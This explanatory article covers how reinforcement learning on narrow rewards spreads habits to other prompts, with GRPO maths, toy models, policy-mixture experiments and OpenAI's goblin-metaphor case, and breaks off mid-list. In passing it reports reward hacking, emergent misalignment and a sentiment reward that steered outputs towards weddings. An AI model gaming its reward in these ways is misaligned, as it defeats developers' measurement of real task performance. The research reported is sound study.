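# How reinforcement learning on narrow tasks changes a language model's behaviour elsewhere

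## What reinforcement learning trains, and what counts as drift

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but at this stage it may well continue a question with more questions, as some texts do. Further training stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

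Reinforcement learning is one of those stages. The model writes replies to a chosen set of prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm changes the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This can also change how the finished model answers the many kinds of prompts that were never scored, sometimes usefully and sometimes in ways the developer neither wanted nor noticed.

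### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt x, the action is the whole reply y, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability of that reply given that prompt. Because the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product over the n tokens of the reply:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

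The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes some replies more likely must make others less likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, therefore describe the training as redistributing probability among replies the model could already produce. The probability of a behaviour, such as putting the answer in a box, is the sum of π(y|x) over all replies y to the prompt x that show it. Researchers cannot compute this sum directly, so they estimate it by sampling replies and counting how many show the behaviour.

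The prompt x includes the user's question and, usually, a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the question. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate. The same question under two system prompts therefore gives two different values of x, and a developer can reward a behaviour under one but not the other.

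### One training step

A step begins with a batch of training prompts. The model generates several replies to each, and each of these generated outputs is a rollout. A scoring rule assigns every rollout a number, the reward. What happens next depends on the algorithm, and a common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt:

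Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips large changes so that a single step cannot move the policy very far.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight were right, every advantage would be zero and the reward would provide no training signal on that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem.

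When the reward arrives only at the end of a reply, every token in the reply gets the same advantage, which can cause drift. If the two correct attempts also opened with a cheerful remark, training makes the remark more likely along with the algebra. Over many groups, these increases are roughly cancelled by decreases if cheerful remarks are just as common among the failed attempts. But if the remarks are more common among the successful attempts, for whatever reason, the model learns to make them more often.

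A behaviour also has to appear in the rollouts before a reward can affect it. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only when they produced one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in size, which makes the comparison less clear, but models that the experimenters had first trained to produce the quotation less often also failed to learn it. Rewards that give partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem.

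### The penalty for moving away

A model that chases reward alone may end up writing strange or broken text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a cost for leaving the neighbourhood of the original model. The quantity to maximise is then:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- E is the average over prompts x from the training set and replies y that the current policy generates.
- r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x.
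- π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour replies that the reference would rarely give.
- β sets the price. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, a small one leaves it freer.

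Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his post-training course, derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is 0.5, the probability of a reply with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, increases by a factor of about 7 over the reference model. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

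The formula applies to each prompt separately. If every reply to a prompt earned the same reward, the factor would cancel and the ideal policy would match the reference model on that prompt. The objective therefore does not favour changing behaviour on prompts the reward does not cover. Real training does not reach this ideal, because it adjusts one set of weights used for every prompt, so behaviour can change on those prompts too. The KL penalty does not directly prevent such side effects, because it is averaged over the training prompts and does not count changes that appear only on other prompts.

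Many recent recipes don't use a penalty. Lambert lists the GLM-5 model and Moonshot AI's Kimi series as examples. His own group set the penalty to zero for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

### Imitation, preference and verification

Post-training uses reinforcement learning alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers token by token. The examples come from people or another model, so SFT can push a model towards text it would hardly ever have written itself. According to the RLHF Book, SFT mostly teaches the question-and-answer format.

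In preference training, an annotator picks the better of two replies. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Other methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. Either way, the language model largely learns style, meaning the manner of a reply (blunt or warm, for instance) rather than its layout.

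In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the method and applied it to about 30,000 prompts, which were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that code can test. A reply earned a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 if it failed. For the mathematics problems, the program had to extract the answer from the reply before comparing it with the correct one. Under such a scheme, a correct answer that the program cannot find earns nothing, so the model can also learn to lay out its replies in a form the program can read, even if the developer cares only about the mathematics.

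Much of the evidence on side effects comes from SFT and is a fairly weak guide to the side effects of reinforcement learning. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models towards each of 24 traits, using SFT, GRPO and other methods, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of GRPO correlated with those of SFT at 0.42.

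### Policy bleed, format leakage and caution shift

The trained context is the set of prompts, system prompts and tasks on which a developer applied a reward. Any other prompt is an untrained context. Drift, in the broad sense, is a change in behaviour that the reward training caused in untrained contexts.

Policy bleed is the general case, in which a behaviour rewarded in one context becomes more common in contexts where it wasn't rewarded. For example, if a developer rewards jokes under a "playful companion" setting, users who never chose that setting might start getting jokes in answers to their tax questions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar case, tracing goblin metaphors to a reward for one optional personality.

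Format leakage is policy bleed in the layout of the output. Tags, templates, markup or boxed answers appear where nobody asked for them. For example, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with boxed answers might write a paragraph of reasoning and box the name of a dish when a user asks what to cook tonight.

A caution shift is a lasting change in how readily a model takes risks, hedges, abstains or declines. For example, if a model has been rewarded for recommending the safer of two investments, a user who later asks it whether to apply for a new job might get mostly a list of what could go wrong. The shift can also be towards bolder advice. The definition excludes caution that a prompt produces and that disappears when the prompt is removed. A developer may also train caution on purpose, and then the concern is that it won't extend to new kinds of decision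 or will wear off.

A model that gives more warnings does not necessarily have better judgement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a set of good traits that included planning for what could go wrong. On health questions, accuracy and the avoidance of errors improved most, which they interpreted as better judgement and not just more hedging or refusal. Many of the situations they built required useful help as well as care, so a model that only refused more often would have failed them.

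"Policy bleed" and "format leakage" are descriptive names, not standard terms. OpenAI uses the term "transfer", and Jagadeesh and colleagues use "broad generalization". Hunter and colleagues use "spillover" to mean the change in one trait when training targets another. Across their 237 successful runs, which included prompting as well as training, the typical spillover was about a quarter the size of the change in the targeted trait. This figure is a rough guide to scale, because each combination of trait, method and model was run only once and a single language model judged the results.

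Engineers also often use "drift" to mean the KL distance from the reference model, while Hunter and colleagues use it for the part of the change that appears whichever trait they target. In their SFT runs, Qwen3.5-9B tended to move back towards its base version from before post-training, and even fine-tuning on deliberately neutral data shifted its traits somewhat. A change after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused it, unless there is a control run that uses the same amount of data and compute and lacks only that reward.

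### What drift is not

Drift differs from loss of capability in that the model can still do what it did before but now tends to do something else. For example, if a model stops adding unwanted boxes when told to answer in prose, it has kept the ability to write prose. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied loss of capability in *RL's Razor*. They found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills better than SFT does at similar performance on the new task, and that the amount of forgetting follows the KL divergence from the base model, measured on that task. These findings leave open whether a model that keeps all its skills has drifted.

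Benchmark scores often don't separate changes in a model's ability from changes in its willingness. After RLVR, the smaller *Tulu 3* model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on the school mathematics test GSM8K, while its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That average doesn't show whether the model became slightly worse at recognising harmful requests or slightly more willing to answer them, or whether the difference is noise.

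Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to guard against it in their quotation experiment, where a model could have rambled on until it produced the rewarded line. This kind of failure occurs on the prompts that carry the reward. It counts as drift when the model's behaviour also changes elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves in broadly harmful or deceptive ways.

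Intended generalisation is harder to separate from bleed, because the difference lies in what the developer wanted. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO only to questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, and the model improved on all the other benchmarks in its test suite, including the Chinese ones. Like bleed, this was a change on prompts that were never rewarded in training. It doesn't count as bleed because the developers wanted it, since training would be of little use if it only improved answers to the training prompts.

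It is just as welcome when training in good conduct improves behaviour elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5% of a training mixture to rewards for beneficial traits, and the resulting model beat an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 alignment-related evaluations outside the training data. But training a good trait can also have harmful effects. When Hunter and colleagues used SFT to make three models more cooperative, all three complied more with harmful requests, with an average increase of 0.84 standard deviations on a log-odds scale.

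## How an update on one kind of prompt reaches other prompts

A model uses the same weights, the billions of stored numbers from which it computes every probability, for all prompts. Rewarding it on algebra problems can therefore also change how it answers a request for a recipe. The size of that change depends on how similarly the model processes the two kinds of prompt.

### The policy gradient

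Write θ for the weights. GRPO and similar algorithms estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to move θ so that the average reward rises fastest:

∇J = E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

As before, E is the average and A is the advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes reply y more likely. A step of size η on a single rollout changes the weights by η · A · ∇ log π(y|x).

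Now take a prompt x′ that never appeared in training, and some reply y′ to it. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probability of that reply by

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · ⟨∇ log π(y′|x′), ∇ log π(y|x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular and positive if they point partly the same way. Nothing in the algorithm makes it zero. The training prompts determine which replies earn a reward, but no term in the formula prevents the model's behaviour on other prompts from changing.

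Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study a policy simple enough to follow by hand. Each prompt is a fixed list of features x, each possible answer a has its own weight vector w, and the inner product of the two gives that answer's score. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights of each answer as follows:

w ← w + η · π(a|x) · (R − R̄) · x

R is the reward for answer a, and R̄ is the average reward the policy currently earns on prompt x. The update step is in the direction of x, so the answer's score on another prompt x′ changes in proportion to ⟨x, x′⟩. The answer's scores on prompts that share features therefore change together.

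A model can give the same answer in different styles, such as "4" and "four". If it starts with no preference among styles and the reward checks only correctness, reinforcement learning with exact gradients provably never creates a preference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from a teacher that favours one style does create one, and this new preference can even cause wrong answers on a task the model had already mastered.

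This protection weakens if one correct style is already more common than another, because the update contains the factor π(a|x) and so increases the more common style's lead. A reward that favours one style removes the protection entirely. The policy, which gives single-token answers, is also far simpler than a language model, and the experiments are simulations of it.

### A toy model with shared and context-specific parameters

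The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose two parameters control a habit. The log-odds of the habit are

- w₀ + s · w₁ in the trained context
- w₀ everywhere else

The parameter w₀ is a general tendency that affects all prompts. The parameter w₁ affects only prompts where the model detects the trained context, for instance from its system prompt, and s is the strength of that signal. At the start of training w₁ is zero, so the habit is equally common inside and outside the trained context.

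Training takes place only in the trained context. A gradient step moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the log-odds there, which is 1 for w₀ and s for w₁. If w₀ rises by c, then w₁ rises by s · c. The log-odds in the trained context rise by c + s · (s · c) = c(1 + s²), and the log-odds elsewhere rise by c. The outside therefore receives this share of the shift:

1/(1 + s²)

Let the habit start at 0.1% of replies, and let training raise its log-odds in context by 4. In context the habit then appears in about 5.2% of replies, whatever the value of s. The rate outside depends heavily on s:

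| Strength of the context signal, s | Share of the shift that reaches the outside | Rate outside after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.15% |

With s = 1, half the shift in log-odds reaches prompts outside training, and the habit becomes about seven times as common there. A model that put the whole change into w₁ would get the same reward with no spread. Gradient ascent doesn't reach that solution, because raising w₀ also raises the reward. To reach it, training would also have to discourage the habit on outside prompts, which is one reason developers mix in other data.

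A real model has a vast number of overlapping features, and nobody can read the value of s from it. The toy model is also limited because behaviour outside the trained context can only move in the same direction as behaviour inside it, and never by more.

### Why a KL penalty on the training prompts is weak protection

A KL penalty computed in the trained context depends only on the log-odds there, so its gradient pulls w₀ and w₁ back in the same proportion, 1 to s, in which the reward pushed them up. The penalty makes the whole shift smaller but leaves the outside share unchanged, so it reduces the spread only by reducing the intended change by the same factor. With s = 1, for example, a penalty that halves the in-context shift from 4 to 2 also halves the outside shift from 2 to 1.

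Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same point about models that take images as well as text. They prove a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task when it trains on a new one:

loss ≤ B · √(H · D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a reply, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one. D has to be measured on the earlier task's prompts. GRPO's penalty uses prompts from the current task, so it bounds the loss only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

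They then trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, from medical questions to navigation. For the 4-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO without the penalty, average accuracy was 59.3% when each task was tested right after training on it, and 48.5% when all five were tested at the end. With the penalty, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%, so the penalty helped this model keep earlier skills. Across the three sizes, though, it consistently reduced learning on new tasks and didn't consistently improve final accuracy. Some indirect protection also fits the toy model, since a smaller shift in training means a smaller shift elsewhere.

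### A rival picture: a mixture of conditional policies

The toy model treats a habit as a quantity that training turns up or down. Another account treats the model as a mixture of complete policies, each with its own behaviour in each context, and training as a change in which of them the model expresses. A workshop paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, sets out the idea, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, develop it in full. The mixture is

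π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

The w's are now the shares of the N policies and add up to one. In the mathematical version, the policies themselves stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes only the shares. Each share comes from an adjustable score zᵢ through a softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent then moves each score at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

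where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward fades towards zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that began with larger shares gain on the others.

Each policy's share of the mixture is the same for every prompt, so when training on one kind of prompt changes the shares, it changes them for all prompts. The model's behaviour on other prompts then depends on how the policies that gained share respond to those prompts. The mixture predicts that a rewarded behaviour will spread if those policies show it in every context, and will stay confined if they show it only where the developer rewarded it.

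Take again the developer who rewards jokes under a "playful companion" setting, and suppose the model is a mixture of three policies:

- a plain policy that never jokes, with a share of 90%
- a broad joker that jokes everywhere, with 6%
- a narrow joker that jokes only under the playful setting, with 4%

In this setting, both jokers earn the full reward and the plain policy earns nothing. Following the equation until the plain policy's share falls to 1% gives the broad joker about 91% and the narrow joker just under 8%. The share of tax answers that contain jokes rises from 6% to about 91%. If the two jokers swap starting shares, the same training raises it only from 4% to just under 8%. The reward is identical in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward curve could not tell which had happened. These numbers are again only an illustration, and the outcome depends on assuming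 that the policies are fixed and separate.

Barzdukas and colleagues built such a mixture on purpose. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice school science questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Both characters give their names, but Alice answers correctly under label A and declines under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After SFT, the model picked each name about half the time.

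They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

The rewarded behaviour, answering correctly, didn't spread to label B, but Alice's name and her habit of declining under that label did, even though neither was part of the reward. The toy model could not produce this result, because its outside rate can't move in the opposite direction. A mixture can also spread habits unrelated to the reward if they belong to the same policy as the rewarded behaviour.

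The effect held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the experimenters replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In a larger version, they built 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels. Reinforcement learning on three labels selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other three fell to zero.

Another version of the setup used dates. Each policy answered questions up to a certain year and declined later ones. Training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 improved the model on each year in turn, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero.

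A variant with two languages fitted the theory less well. One policy reasoned in English and answered under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered under label B. After reinforcement learning on label B, the model always reasoned in Chinese under that label but sometimes went back to English under label A. The choice of policy evidently still depended partly on the prompt, as in the toy model.

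These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among policies that a model already contains. It is still unclear whether ordinary post-training produces a model with such a mixture, because here SFT created the mixture and the model's outputs named the policy in use. Both accounts could well hold in a real model, with some habits shifting gradually and others appearing together as part of a character.

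### Changes in tokens and weights

Measurements on larger models show that RLVR changes less of a model than its effect on scores might suggest. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with versions trained with two RLVR recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL. It compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at every position in the trained models' answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference under DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger steps, and more than 98% showed almost no difference under SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

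Changing a few tokens is enough to reproduce the trained model's accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the original model write answers, but had the trained model, SimpleRL, choose the token wherever the two models differed strongly. This replaced fewer than 4% of the tokens, under 40 per answer, and raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the same level as SimpleRL. Replacing about 5% of the tokens in SimpleRL's answers with the original model's choices lowered accuracy back to about 8%.

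These results are from mathematics, the kind of prompt that RLVR rewarded, so they don't show how many tokens change in a recipe or a letter. But if fewer than 40 tokens can triple a model's accuracy, finding that most token probabilities hardly changed is poor evidence that its behaviour stayed the same.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning left more of the stored weights unchanged than SFT did. The unchanged share was between 36% and 92% after reinforcement learning, compared with between 0.6% and 18.8% after SFT.

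Rounding partly explains why many weights appear unchanged after training. Training software often stores weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that very small changes are rounded away. When Zhu and colleagues increased the step size, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they trained in a more precise format, and the resulting model performed just as well. So the unchanged weights are not a part of the model that training leaves alone to preserve old behaviour.

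The location of the changes is more informative. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data, with several reinforcement learning algorithms. In one layer, they divided the number of weights changed in both of two runs by the number changed in either. This overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Training on mathematics and training on code therefore tend to change some of the same weights. This is consistent with the location depending more on the model than on the task, and it gives no sign of separate compartments that would confine a habit to the context where it was learned. But two updates can change the same weights in different directions, so the overlap doesn't show that behaviour spreads.

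### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics questions. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not gone through post-training. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other two with SFT on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, with its "thinking" mode on for one copy's solutions and off for the other's.

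Researchers measured changes inside the models by reducing their internal activations to two main directions and calculating how far the centre of the activations had moved. They also tested the models on tasks unlike mathematics, including IFEval, which tests instruction following, and CoQA, which tests question answering in a conversation.

| | Base model | Reinforcement learning | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
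|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal shift on mathematics | – | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Internal shift on other reasoning tasks | – | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Internal shift on non-reasoning tasks | – | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |
| IFEval score | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA score | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model's internal representations least in every row of the table. The RL model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, also stayed closer to the base model's on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. But on non-reasoning tasks, its internal shift was almost as large as that of the SFT model with thinking. Training on mathematics alone also nearly tripled the CoQA score, a large improvement on prompts for which the model had never been rewarded. The base model may simply have learned to give usable answers.

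The main explanation for the gap is that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues call this RL's razor. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, to which it already gave fairly high probability. They tested this with four methods on science questions. Two methods used the model's own replies, and one of these used only the correct ones. The other two used outside text, one with wrong answers as counterexamples and one without. The two that used the model's own replies caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to the original, so the source of the text mattered more than the use of negative examples.

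SFT can also provide this benefit. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on replies from one that had already gone through reinforcement learning, the new model kept its old skills as well as the reinforcement-learned model did. In a small image-recognition experiment, they worked out the set of correct labels closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

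The link between KL divergence and forgetting was stronger in the image experiment, where divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, than in language models, where it accounted for 71%. Replies to this work have been mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link on one dataset, but on another, more divergence often went with less forgetting. Each combination of model and task had only six runs, so neither result is firm.

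Luo and colleagues challenge the broader claim that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. In their five-task sequence, GRPO without a KL penalty lost about 11 points between the score just after each task and the final score, while SFT lost about 22. On separate general benchmarks, the average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT. These results confirm that GRPO forgets less than SFT, but show that it still forgets substantially. Luo and colleagues also attribute RL's razor partly to GRPO's KL penalty, but this misreads Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained without one.

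In theory, too, reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in limiting forgetting depends on certain conditions. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in a simplified model that SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting policy's likely outputs form a single cluster. With several clusters, which they consider closer to a language model, reinforcement learning was more robust to forgetting. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs an old behaviour if it is well separated from the new one and the training target explicitly keeps it. Training that rewards jokes or a cautious tone may meet neither condition.

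RL's razor also does little to predict which other prompts a habit will reach. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the perfect policy closest to the starting one, but they measure closeness on the training prompts. In the toy model, a change entirely in w₀ and a change entirely in w₁ can have the same KL divergence in the trained context, even though the w₀ change would spread the habit to every other prompt and the w₁ change would spread it to none.

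### Small average drift and a large change in one habit

Average measures of drift are dominated by what a model does often, so a rare habit hardly registers in them. In the toy model with s = 1, the habit rose outside the trained context from 0.1% of replies to 0.73%. If nothing else about the replies changed, the KL divergence on those prompts would be

0.0073 · ln(0.0073/0.001) + 0.9927 · ln(0.9927/0.999) ≈ 0.008

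For a behaviour that appears in half of all replies, the same divergence would mean a rise to about 56%. Averaged over a 500-token reply, the divergence is less than 0.00002 per token, so ordinary measurement noise could hide a sevenfold increase in a rare behaviour.

Even a divergence measured on the right prompts gives only a loose guarantee. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) covers any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of replies that show a habit. The average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) on those prompts. For a divergence of 0.008, that limit is about 13 percentage points. This is a useful limit for a benchmark score of 70%, but it allows a habit that starts at 0.1% to rise far more than sevenfold. To find out whether a habit like the goblin metaphors has spread, a developer has to count it directly on prompts where nobody rewarded it.

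## A rewarded style that spread: the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of ChatGPT noticed that it kept comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples they reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". In an explanation published on 29 April 2026, OpenAI said that it had rewarded a playful style under one optional setting, and that mentions of creatures had also become more common for users who never chose that setting.

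### Two rises and a cluster

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. It published no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a typical user would have seen either word.

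A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us* reports complaints that the word "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". A second internal analysis found that creature language was especially common in replies to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

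Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To turn these shares into rates, let m be the average number of mentions per response across ChatGPT:

- under Nerdy: (66.7 / 2.5) · m ≈ 26.7m
- everywhere else: (33.3 / 97.5) · m ≈ 0.34m

Dividing the first by the second shows that goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. Even so, a third of all goblin mentions occurred in conversations that didn't use Nerdy.

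The factor of 78 doesn't measure the effect of the reward. A model that had never received the reward would still mention goblins sometimes if its system prompt asked for playful language. People who choose a nerdy mentor may also talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are on topic.

### The reward audit

Mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to sort outputs generated during reinforcement learning, then compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for scoring outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

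Outputs should be compared on the same problem because creatures come up more naturally in some tasks than others, and some tasks are easier to score well on. An algorithm such as GRPO makes a similar comparison during training. Suppose the model writes eight replies to one prompt, and the two that mention a goblin score 0.8 while the other six score 0.7. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the goblin replies get the same advantage, about +1.73, as the two right answers in the earlier algebra example. A slight preference for goblins can therefore have a large effect when the replies are otherwise about equally good. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, and real scores vary for many reasons, which would weaken the effect.

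The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Replies with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that instead. Rescoring the same replies with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would settle this, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction makes little difference to the habit's growth under Nerdy, because training raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring replies contain. It matters more for the repair, because a reward that favours playfulness in general could promote some other tic once the goblins are gone.

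An older case at the same company involved a similarly flawed reward that applied to every prompt. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a team under Paul Christiano trained a GPT model too hard against a second model that scored text for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the trained model ended up steering every output towards a wedding party. The goblin case is stranger because the metaphors spread to other prompts even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt.

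### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

To see whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in those without it.

This result is stronger than it may sound, because for a rare word an equal relative rise is an almost equal shift in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). When p is small, 1−p is close to one, so multiplying p by some factor k adds about ln k to the log-odds whatever the starting rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions triple from 1% to 3% of replies under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere. The second rise is a hundred times smaller in percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 1.12 under Nerdy and by 1.10 elsewhere. In the toy model of shared and context-specific parameters,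 this would mean that nearly the whole shift was in the general tendency.

Production traffic shows a different pattern. PC Gamer reported figures from an OpenAI chart that compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2 for each personality. The last column below is the logarithm of the growth factor, which approximates the log-odds shift when a word is rare.

| Personality | Change in mentions | Growth factor | Approximate log-odds shift |
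|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Mentions fell under the two remaining personalities, Efficient and Professional. By this measure, the Default personality's shift was only about 13% as large as Nerdy's, whereas the samples from training suggest it was nearly as large.

The two measures also imply different origins for the gap between Nerdy and the rest. If mentions rise by the same proportion everywhere, the ratio between any two settings does not change, so a 78-fold gap would have to predate the training that OpenAI tracked. In the production figures, the growth factor for mentions under Nerdy was about 24 times that under Default. If Default represents everything outside Nerdy, and the 78-fold gap applies to GPT-5.4, the gap in GPT-5.2 was only about threefold.

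The training samples and the chart may both be accurate. The samples follow one course of training, while the chart compares two released models that could differ in many other ways and were answering real users' questions. Some personalities may also have suppressed the habit, as a prompt for terse or businesslike replies plausibly would. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results. Its evidence that the habit grew outside the Nerdy personality is stronger than its evidence for any estimate of how much of the habit spread from there.

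### From rollouts to fine-tuning data

The habit could have reached other prompts by two routes. One is direct spread during reinforcement learning, through the weights that all prompts share. The rise without the prompt during training is the main evidence for it. The other route passes through the data. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours playful replies.
2. Some of the favoured replies contain a verbal tic.
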